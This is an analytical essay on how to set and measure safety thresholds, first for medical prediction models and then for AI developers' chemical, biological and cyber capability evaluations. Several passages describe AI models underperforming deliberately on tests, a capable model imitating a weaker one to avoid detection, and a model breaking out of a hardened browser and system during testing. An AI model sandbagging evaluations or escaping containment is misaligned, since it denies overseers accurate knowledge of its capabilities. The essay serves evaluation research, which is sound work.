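Discrimination and calibration can also rank models differently. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023) describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was less well calibrated. Neither measure shows how much discrimination is worth giving up for better calibration, whereas net benefit reflects both.

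Cook's criticism is strongest for predictions. A tumor is already malignant or benign when the doctor examines it, so there is no such ceiling on how well a test could separate the two, and Cook accepts that discrimination is of most interest in diagnosis. The cholesterol example shows that a small improvement in ranking can come with changes in risk that matter a great deal to some patients, not that AUC measures ranking badly. Hand makes a separate objection, that AUC weighs errors differently for each test.

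### The search for an "optimal" cut-off

Researchers often avoid the question of harms and benefits by letting the data choose the cut-off. A popular method maximizes Youden's index, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950:

J = hit rate + specificity − 1 = hit rate − false-alarm rate.

Test A has a J of 0.70 and test B has 0.65, so the index favors A. At a treatment threshold of 10%, the net benefits in the table are exactly a tenth of these values, because when the threshold equals the share of patients who are ill, net benefit is that share multiplied by J. Choosing a cut-off by Youden's index therefore means acting as if the right threshold were the prevalence of the disease, regardless of the treatment's effects. In the ovarian study, that threshold would be 49%, higher than any the clinicians considered reasonable. Van Calster and colleagues call the practice inconsistent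 with decision theory.

Another common method is to require a minimum hit rate. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children*, published in August 2026, set its cut-off so that the model would identify at least 80% of the high-risk children. The same hit rate implies different risk thresholds in different settings. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width and the test discriminates as well as test A, a hit rate of 80% means treating everyone whose risk is above 15% in a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, but everyone whose risk is above 1.6% where one in a hundred is ill. Van Calster and colleagues reject the partial AUC for the same reason.

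McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) had already pointed out that the best cut-off depends on whether the doctor is concerned with patients' health, money or the information a test provides, so a cut-off that is optimal for one purpose can be poor for another.

Swets and colleagues describe how manufacturers chose the cut-offs for HIV blood tests and published no reasons for them. Two tests with the same AUC of 0.97 had such different cut-offs that one caught 95% of infections with a false-alarm rate of 17%, while the other caught 92% with a rate of 5%. The cut-offs were meant for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, but they stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. They were also the same for groups with estimated infection rates ranging from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. If the harms and benefits were equal in all these groups, a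 positive result should have required evidence thousands of times stronger in the group with the lowest rate than in the group with the highest.

Even after two positive tests, a person may be unlikely to be infected. At a company where 0.3% of employees carried the virus, an employee who tested positive on both a screening and a confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of being infected.

### Objections to net benefit

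Net benefit avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it needs a treatment threshold. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* argues that in most applications nobody knows, or can measure, the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one. Vickers and colleagues reply that no model can guide treatment without a threshold. A doctor who learns that a patient's risk is 40% can't act on it without some idea of whether that is high. The reply shows that doctors need a threshold, but it doesn't help them choose a good one.

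In practice, researchers look at a range of thresholds. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, from June 2026, used 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. All four are higher than the usual rate of bleeding after the operation and lower than a risk at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. If one test has the highest net benefit across the whole range, doctors who disagree about the threshold can still agree on the test. The curves for tests A and B cross at 7.7%, so neither is better across the whole range from 5% to 25%, and someone has to decide how much harm a false alarm does in order to choose between them.

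Net benefit also leaves out the harm of testing unless the researcher subtracts it. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would test with a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting the reciprocal of that number. If test B were an invasive procedure that a doctor would perform on at most 100 people for each case found, its net benefit would fall by 0.01. At the 5% threshold, this would reduce it to 0.071, below test A's.

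van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) raise a problem that affects every measure calculated from past patients. A model can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose it predicts that a certain group will die soon even with treatment, and doctors stop treating them. If treatment would have helped, the patients die because of the prediction, and their deaths make the model look accurate. van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can harm patients while its discrimination or calibration remains good. Net benefit calculated from the same records would also count those deaths as correct predictions. Researchers therefore need to find out whether patients do better when doctors use the model, for example by comparing them with patients whose doctors don't.

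### What medicine has settled and what remains open

The two camps now agree more than they once did. Cook and Vickers both co-wrote *Assessing the performance of prediction models* (Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues, 2010), which presented AUC, calibration and newer measures in one framework. Van Calster and colleagues published the final version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, in December 2025. It assesses 32 measures and recommends that researchers always report AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the estimated risks of people with and without the disease.

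Another criterion in the guidance is whether a measure is "proper", meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can't be expected to score better than one with the right probabilities. Accuracy isn't proper at most useful thresholds. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's underestimates, its calibration and hit rate improved, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell because the corrected model also flagged more benign tumors. The net reclassification improvement, a popular measure of how many patients a new model moves to a better risk category, isn't proper either.

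Other recent advice agrees on the main points. *TRIAGE*, reporting guidance from February 2026, asks researchers to explain why they chose their measures of discrimination, calibration and usefulness. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review from September 2026, says that AUC is not enough and that the threshold should depend on the consequences. Many false alarms are acceptable when a tool selects patients for closer monitoring, but not when it recommends eye surgery.

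Statisticians still disagree about how to treat uncertainty in net benefit. Vickers and colleagues compare choosing a test to choosing between two bus routes. They argue that someone in a hurry should take the route that has been faster on average, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. But a hospital can also wait for more data. At a threshold of 10%, test A's net benefit is 0.005 higher than test B's. If B flags everyone A flags, the standard error of that difference is about 0.004, so a new sample of 1,000 patients could easily reverse the order. Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help show whether more research is needed.

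When a model is badly calibrated, different methods of turning harms into a cut-off can also give different results. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless operation, the formula gives a threshold of 10%. The expected cost method instead tries every cut-off on the data and keeps the one with the lowest total harm. For ADNEX this was 6%, as expected for a model that underestimates risk. The lower cut-off corrects for the error in that group of patients but may be wrong at a hospital where the model's estimates are accurate.

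The largest open question is how to set the values for harms and benefits. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine a treatment threshold, which shifts with the patient's condition and with the weight that doctors and patients give to each risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that clinicians haven't widely adopted the formula, partly because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from those at which doctors treat. Doctors might be making mistakes, or the values in the formula might leave out something that doctors and patients care about.

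## What developers' safety thresholds measure now

Unlike a medical treatment threshold, which can be a probability, AI developers' safety thresholds describe what someone could do with a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an alternative that would measure risk directly, a numerical limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. But the Forum, an industry body, considers such a limit hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. Developers' biosafety thresholds have instead converged on "non-expert uplift", meaning help for non-experts, such as specialized knowledge and troubleshooting.

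Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing *novel* weapons of that kind. A well-resourced team would then no longer need to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need for each.

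These definitions describe what people could achieve with a model, and none contains a test score. Most tests measure the model alone, so someone has to judge what the scores imply.

### The scores for Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September 2026. The first three tests in the table concern known weapons, and the others concern novel ones.

| Test | What the model does | Result | Mark |
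|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Designs a whole process | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Screening test | Designs DNA sequences | 1 target of 10 | All 10 targets |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Chooses among answers | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| RNA design | Proposes new sequences | Above the mark | 75th percentile of 57 people |
| RNA prediction | Estimates a property of given sequences | Above the 90th percentile | 75th percentile of 57 people |
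| Capsid prediction | Gives each sequence a probability of working | Above the mark | AUC of a simple software baseline |

Anthropic calls the marks "benchmarks of notable capability". Crossing one doesn't settle whether a model has reached CB-1 or CB-2.

The two long virology tasks give production scores, and Mythos 5.1 crossed the threshold on both, though by only 0.01 on the first. The screening test also gives a production score, but Anthropic has little confidence in it and plans to drop the test. Its automatic grader may make both misses and false alarms, rejecting some workable designs and passing others that would fail in a laboratory.

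The RNA test measures production and ranking on the same material. The model receives RNA sequences with measurements of an unnamed property and must work out how the sequence affects it. It then predicts the property for new sequences and designs its own sequences to score highly. The prediction score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. Like AUC, it doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. The design score is the true value of the property for the best sequence the model proposes. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given the same task to 57 people since 2018, most of them strong candidates for jobs that combine biology and machine learning.

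Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, and the marks apply to the average. A second, higher mark requires the average to beat the best human participant. One attempt beat that person at prediction. The average is the right measure for someone who runs the model once, but someone who runs it eight times and can identify the best attempt will get a better result. This is feasible for prediction, because the user can hold back some of the measured sequences and check each attempt against them.

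### The experts' average as a mark

The Virology Capabilities Test is the clearest example of a recognition score. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question presents an experimental scenario, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Anthropic describes the test as multiple-choice, but the card for Mythos 5.1 doesn't give the number of options or the scoring rule.

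The experts' 22.1% is below the 25% that guessing would earn on questions with four options and one right answer, so the questions must have more options or stricter scoring. Under one strict rule, each question would list several statements, any number of which could be true, and respondents would get credit only for judging all of them correctly.

If the test works that way, response bias can have a very large effect. Judges A and B, introduced earlier, have the same d′ of 2.05, but A is much more reluctant to accept a statement. Suppose that a question has three true statements and three false ones, and that errors on different statements are independent. Judge A accepts each true statement with probability 0.5 and rejects each false one with probability 0.98, so its chance of getting the whole question right is

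0.5³ × 0.98³ ≈ 0.12.

For judge B, the chance is

0.85³ × 0.846³ ≈ 0.37.

A would fall well below the experts' average and B well above it, though they discriminate equally well. The gap depends on the format:

| Format | Guessing | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statement, true or false | 50% | 74% | 85% |
| One true statement among four | 25% | 83% | 83% |
| Six statements, all of which must be judged correctly | 1.6% | 12% | 37% |

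Real errors probably cluster in the harder questions. If so, both judges would get more questions completely right than these figures show, and the gap between them could be larger or smaller.

The experts' average could contain the same bias. Under the strict rule, experts with no response bias and a d′ of about 1.5 would score 22%. Experts who discriminate as well as judges A and B would get the same score if they set their criterion at about 0.7 because they are used to withholding judgment until they have seen the data. A model could therefore beat the experts through better discrimination or a less cautious criterion.

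This ambiguity makes little difference for Mythos 5.1. To reach 58% under the strict rule, a judge needs a d′ of at least about 2.7, whatever its criterion, unless the wording gives the answers away. The ambiguity would matter more for a model that scored 15%, because that model might know as much as the experts.

The mark also no longer distinguishes leading models from one another. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5, a much older model, at 48%, which is already more than twice the experts' average. Small differences between recent scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its testing software to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order.

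### AUC as a capability mark

The capsid test is the only one of the six that Anthropic scores by AUC, which the card calls AUROC. A capsid is a virus's outer shell, and the test involves a harmless kind of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Mythos 5.1 estimated the probability that each of 1,000 unpublished variants of this virus's shell would assemble properly. Dyno compared these estimates with laboratory results.

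This design avoids several of the problems with recognition scores. All models judge the same variants, laboratory results determine the correct answers, and a model that gives every variant a low probability isn't penalized if it ranks them correctly. Because the variants are unpublished, a model can't have memorized the results.

The mark is the AUC of unrefined ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences much as language models are trained on text. A language model given neither ESM-2 nor a collection of sequences to learn from crosses the mark if its average AUC is higher. Mythos 5.1 crossed it with the highest score of any model tested under that condition. It did slightly worse than Opus 5 in two of the four other conditions, which supplied ESM-2 or training data.

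Beating ESM-2 shows that a language model has useful knowledge of its own about these proteins. It doesn't show how the model compares with a specialist, because no people have taken the test. Anthropic calls the test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient".

AUC may also be the wrong summary for Anthropic's intended use, which is to filter candidates so that more of those tested in the laboratory succeed. Suppose that half the 1,000 variants work and a laboratory can test only 50. Judge D, from the earlier example, and another judge, E, both have an AUC of 0.75. Judge D is certain about half of the working variants, so all 50 of its choices would succeed. Judge E can rule out half of the failures but can't tell the remaining variants apart, so only about 33 of its 50 choices would succeed.

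Anthropic had a similar problem with the RNA test. The prediction score for the best 5% of sequences distinguished recent models better than the score for all sequences. The marks still use the score for all sequences, to keep results comparable with those of earlier models and the human participants.

### Which version of the model took the tests

To limit refusals, Anthropic used a helpful-only version from an earlier stage of training. Several of the scores for known weapons came from this version, while the scores on the RNA and capsid tests came from the final version. Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the dangerous tasks.

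Those remaining refusals can't undermine a result already above its mark, because answering more questions would only have raised it. They could matter for the screening test, where the model fell far short, and even more for the human-run tests, where experts also used a helpful-only version. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses these experts found are somewhat more pronounced in that version than in the final one. Those weaknesses were the main reason for deciding that the model hadn't reached CB-2, so if Anthropic is right, the tests make the final model seem safer than it is.

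Anthropic replies that similar weaknesses are easy to see in the final version, but has modestly lowered its confidence in the assessment. It could test this claim directly by giving both versions the same harmless research problems and having experts grade the results without knowing which version produced them.

Deliberate underperformance would be harder to rule out. Anthropic found no instances of it through monitoring, but that is limited reassurance because the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' study often failed to recognize it.

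### What decided the verdict on novel weapons

Mythos 5.1 crossed the first mark on every automated test for novel weapons, and Anthropic concluded that on the RNA task it matched top performers in the American job market. Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2. It considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient, partly because they cover short, well-defined tasks chosen to bring out particular skills, while a weapons program would be long and open-ended.

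The verdict therefore relied heavily on experts who developed scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the kind of rare insight a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved experts meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

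Anthropic identified four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

- The model rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however they prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing of a problem, made overly optimistic plans, and overlooked how errors build up over many steps.
- It sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of real publications.
- It gave rough guesses as if they were firm estimates, and planned work that the available space and staff couldn't support.

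The first weakness is in production, so recognition scores would not reveal it. The others involve both production and judgment. These errors do more harm to novices than to experts, because an expert is more likely to notice that a figure is a guess and correct it. Better prompts and software reduced some of the weaknesses, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted.

The evidence on judgment was more mixed than the list implies. In another exercise, Anthropic's science fellows reported that the model challenged weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad, though they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. The plans they produced with it were only marginally feasible. A model that can sort options but rarely proposes new ones shows the kind of gap between recognition and production described earlier.

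A tabletop exercise gave some evidence in the other direction. Frontier Design Group, an outside organization, paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and asked each team to plan a defense against a crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. Five teams are too few to estimate the remaining gap, and planning a defense on paper may take less practical knowledge than building a weapon would.

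### How hard the model tried, and how many experts judged it

A reader can agree with the verdict and still doubt that the tests showed the model at its best. On the RNA task, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing time and a million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the model's successor, so one attempt probably costs much less than a few hours of a specialist's time. An attacker with money could give the model far more computing time and tokens.

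Anthropic's results suggest this might help. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in a second version of the RNA test, which gave it 24 hours of computing time, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra time or the reports made the difference, but testing several budgets without the reports would answer that. If scores were still rising at the largest budget, the average at two hours would be a lower limit on what the model can do.

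The small number of experts is a bigger problem because their opinions carried so much weight. If three randomly chosen experts rate a model and none gives it the top score, as many as 63% of similar experts might still do so, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten experts, the figure is 26%. One person can also shift the result considerably, as in the chemistry panel. If the two favorable experts each gave a 3, the score for help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, the median is 3 but the mean is 2.

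Anthropic reports no independent assessment of its overall verdict on chemical and biological weapons, though one would help. Outside organizations built several of the tests and graded some of the results, which is a narrower task than checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

### When saturated tests stop deciding anything

Anthropic's verdicts have become less clear as models improve. Anthropic called its CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic later placed Claude Opus 5.5 between the same two thresholds because that model still had several of the weaknesses found in Mythos 5.1.

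The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports another modest improvement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of two planning exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic again decided that the model hadn't reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what higher number would have changed the decision, and doubts that this method will reveal a sudden advance before it happens.

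The number of workdays a model saves is closer to the definition of CB-2 than any score the model earns alone, because it describes what a team gains. But it doesn't measure whether the team could have succeeded. A model could save a team weeks of reading and calculation without supplying the one insight the project needs.

In other areas, Anthropic has already stopped relying on tests that are too easy for models. Its threshold for automated AI research is either a model that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or a dramatic acceleration of progress. Models had already beaten the best human scores on many of the automated research tasks, so Anthropic didn't run those tasks for Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on measures of the company's pace of progress. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, a helpful-only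 version of the model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and the targets were simulated.

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, used task results, a questionnaire and an interview at Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.2's ability to automate AI research. METR found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text, though METR approved the final version.

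### Demonstrated attacks at OpenAI

Before OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it had concluded from internal tests and expert assessments only that it couldn't rule that level out, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. In later tests, Astra carried out attacks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In an internal test that OpenAI had built from recently disclosed flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led testing, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

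These are production results, and they are easier to interpret than a score of 0.81 on a design task. The attack either works or it doesn't, so the grader makes few errors. A single success proves that the model can carry out the attack under the conditions of the test, whatever its average score. A run of failures would have been much weaker evidence, because a model that has the ability can still refuse or fail deliberately.

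Biological tests can't offer the same proof, because nobody can safely build a weapon to check whether a plan works. Testers instead use harmless substitutes, written plans and expert opinion, all of which can introduce error. This may explain why OpenAI could use working attacks to reach its verdict on Astra, while Anthropic is somewhat uncertain in its judgment that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities.

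Some outside tests of OpenAI's models measure refusals directly. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. If a refusal counts as "yes", the hit rate is 66% and the false-alarm rate is 1%, which give a d′ of 2.7 and a c of about 0.96. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Under the equal-width model, GPT-5.6 Sol could refuse 90% of them without recognizing them any better, but it would also refuse about 7% of the safe ones. SecureBio notes that the best performers combine the model's own refusals with separate safeguards, which could improve discrimination as well as shift the criterion.

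### What crossing a threshold leads to

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* pairs each threshold with a plan for reducing the risk and recommended levels of security. The framework's latest version, from April 2026, covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, giving it first to a group of testers.

For models at CB-1, such as Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's measures include filters that check conversations as they happen, controls on who can be exempt from them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and protection against theft of the model. Earlier models already had these safeguards, so little changed when Mythos 5.1 also crossed the marks for known weapons. Although Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, Anthropic went beyond the CB-1 safeguards by restricting access to biology research that could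 be used for harm, as it had done with Mythos 5.

Several developers also took such precautions in 2025. These reduce the harm if a test misses a dangerous capability, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell what evidence would lead to stricter measures.

Anthropic releases the same model under two names to limit how much false alarms obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Since the model is identical, comparing the two shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards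 intervened. The average reduction on this test is less than one percentage point, but it could be much larger for a virologist whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

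## Which measure should trigger a safety threshold

Developers currently weigh several scores together and let experts decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Outsiders could check a fixed rule more easily, but the rule would have to specify which score counts. That could be a recognition score, a production score, or a production score that testers collect only when the recognition score is high. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends deciding this while designing the tests, before the results are in. It also asks developers to explain why a model at the chosen level makes a particular threat more likely.

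### Triggering on recognition

Nobody seems to have published a complete case for triggering on recognition alone, but one can assemble it from arguments that researchers have made separately:

1. Refusals and other biases are cheap to change, so developers should base safeguards on ability.
2. Ability stays the same when the biases change.
3. Recognition scores measure ability without the biases.
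4. A model that recognizes right answers about a dangerous subject can help someone cause harm.

Refusals seem to be a weak barrier. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices access to several leading models from 2025, and 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. The trigger is supposed to decide whether a model needs safeguards, so it shouldn't rely on those already in place. These include watching for attempts to get around refusals, which a developer might cite in defense, along with outsiders' inability to retrain a model they reach only through a chat window. If refusals lower the score, existing safeguards can prevent a model from triggering stronger ones. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists this problem among the barriers to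 effective testing, because companies report risks only after applying safety measures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' frameworks commonly require a capability test before such measures and an assessment of the remaining risk afterwards.

The evidence is mixed on whether ability stays the same. In the studies described earlier, system prompts mostly moved the criterion, but Laubrock found that post-training can also damage discrimination. A cautious developer would test both the helpful-only version and the final version, and apply the threshold to the higher result.

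Existing recognition tests don't always exclude bias either. Zhang and colleagues describe the Virology Capabilities Test as requiring respondents to mark every correct statement in a list of 4 to 10. Caution greatly lowered judge A's score in this kind of format. A trigger based on AUC would avoid this problem.

Clues in the answer options push scores up instead, and they are hard to remove. In HellaSwag, models choose the most sensible ending for a passage, and GoldenSwag is a corrected version of that test. A classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone got 87% right on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. Even if one classifier finds few clues in a test, another might find more.

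The step from recognizing answers to causing harm is the most doubtful. Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that a probe ranked first but the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts. If no user can get the model to write such an answer, guarding it prevents no harm. Gekhman and colleagues warn, however, that undisclosed knowledge could surface unexpectedly. Calderon and colleagues' results give this warning some support, since reasoning let models recover many facts they couldn't recall directly. But both studies tested single facts, and a workable plan combines many. A recognition trigger is therefore better at warning of what future methods might bring out of a model than at showing what most users can get from it today.

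### Triggering on production

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for testing how much more harm people could do with a model than with existing tools. Their trials would compare people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The main result is the uplift ratio,

U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it),

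and they suggest that regulators require a review when U exceeds a set value. Chandak and colleagues share the underlying premise, that what matters in the end is what models generate, but they are writing about ordinary benchmarks and propose no safety trigger.

Harm comes from what a model gives its users, which includes judgments as well as plans. For example, telling a laboratory which of its designs will fail could save it months of work. This supports measuring what users achieve with the model's help, which for some users depends more on its judgment than on the plans it writes.

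Triggering on production also assumes that the score shows what users will be able to get from the model. Refusals and unskilled users can both lower the score. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices working with models scored 0.25 on a molecular biology test, while a model working alone scored 0.49, and users may learn to do better. Companies may also be testing the wrong version of a model. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that companies underestimate the risk unless they test versions specially trained to show how well a model can perform a dangerous task.

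Vaccaro and colleagues would vary the conditions that could make users more effective, such as practice with the model, better tools, more computing power and further training of the model. But each added condition requires more participants, and none can cover a method that nobody has invented yet. A developer can instead set the trigger below the level it considers dangerous, which reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Google DeepMind's framework has early-warning tests with their own alert thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

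Trials with people also give imprecise estimates when success is rare. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks that stand in for making a virus. Of these, 77 could use leading models and 76 could use only the internet. Four people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five without, so U was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

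Whether this is reassuring depends on where the trigger is set. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning trials around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The interval excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's.

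The ratio can mislead in small trials. If nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. One trial in their review had eight people per group. If everyone in such a trial had a 5% chance of success, with or without the model, U would still be infinite 22% of the time.

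Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the worrying effect, at the usual 5% significance level. At that minimum, both error rates are 5%, so a trial that follows their argument should accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

### Using both in order

A two-stage rule would start with a recognition test and move to production tests only if the model scored high. No one appears to have published this exact rule, but Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar one. They would predict uplift from ordinary benchmark scores and reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the logic behind such rules: a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but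 one that passes may still not be dangerous. Testing in stages is also practical. Trials with people are expensive, slow and ethically constrained, as *BioTIER* (2026) notes, so they can't replace tests that developers can run on every model.

The rule works only if a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones also can't produce right answers. Chandak and colleagues show that this holds when a question has exactly one right answer, because a model that always produces that answer can judge any proposed answer by comparing it with its own. The comparison fails when a question has many right answers, since a proposed answer can differ from the model's and still be correct.

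Production can then be easier than judgment. In one of their examples, the task is to produce two networks of points and lines that differ in structure. Giving them different numbers of lines is enough, whereas deciding whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure can be much harder. A reliable outside check can also replace the model's judgment, because it identifies the rare working design even if the model cannot.

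Technical plans usually have many correct forms, so these exceptions matter. A model might reproduce a procedure that was common in its training data but be unable to say whether an altered version would work. Sun and colleagues similarly found that, in mathematics, models solved nearly all the problems but missed many flawed solutions. When Chandak and colleagues compared open models of different sizes, production and judgment scores were close, and the smaller models were worse at judging. To pass their judgment test, a model had to give the right verdict on every option. A screen that used this standard would sometimes clear a model that can produce the answers.

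*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that discrimination is necessary for competence, where discrimination means telling questions apart. If a model can't tell two questions apart and no answer is right for both, it must get at least one of them wrong. This doesn't prove the premise that a model must be able to judge answers in order to produce them. A program that merely copies its input distinguishes every question from every other but has no information about the answers.

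It is easier to defend the weaker premise that a screen is unlikely to miss a model that often writes a particular right answer. Such a model gives that answer a high probability, so the screen should catch it if this probability is among the scores. Testers would also need to include the kind of answer the model tends to write and set a low cut-off.

Even then, a low score rules out danger only if the model is cooperating. Mahran shows that a capable model could in principle imitate a weaker one exactly, so that no test of its behavior would reveal the difference. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often rely on the assumption that a model can't do harm with a capability it hasn't shown in tests. The screen must also cover the dangerous subject. *Frontier AI Auditing*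 (2026) warns that some systems, such as those trained on certain kinds of data, might be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general benchmarks.

When a model's recognition score is high, the production tests that follow may still be inconclusive. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that measures as drastic as halting development need evidence that would convince a skeptic. It describes a hypothetical "gold standard" trial in which non-experts each get $50,000 and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus, and half of them have AI mentors. The essay leaves open whether a success rate of 5% or 50% would be alarming enough. One reader pointed out that if both groups often succeeded, the situation would be bad but safeguards on models would do little to improve it.

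A developer also has to decide what to do during a trial of that length. It could apply the safeguards as soon as the recognition score reaches its threshold, then lift them if the production test scores are low. A false alarm would then restrict the model for some months rather than permanently.

### What the user already knows

The right trigger also depends on who might misuse the model. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A novice who follows the plan exactly ends up with a working plan only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. An expert who notices and corrects three quarters of the errors ends up with one 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. A test that gives credit for each correct step would score this model at 0.80. It would give the same score to a model that gets every step right in 80% of its plans and every step wrong in the rest.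 If the main concern is misuse by novices, testers should therefore report how often the whole plan works.

An expert may not need a model to write a plan. Suppose an expert has eleven candidate designs, one of which works, and can afford to test only one. A random choice succeeds 9% of the time. If a model with a d′ of 2 ranks the designs, the formula for one right answer among many wrong ones gives a 66% chance that the working design comes first. The model contributes no ideas of its own, so a test of the designs it writes might miss the danger.

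Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. The models in their trial had done well on biology benchmarks, but experts write those questions, and many novices lack an expert's ability to tell when an answer is wrong and know what to ask next. On the DNA assembly task, models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were right about as often. On the cell-growing task, where step-by-step instructions were more useful, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

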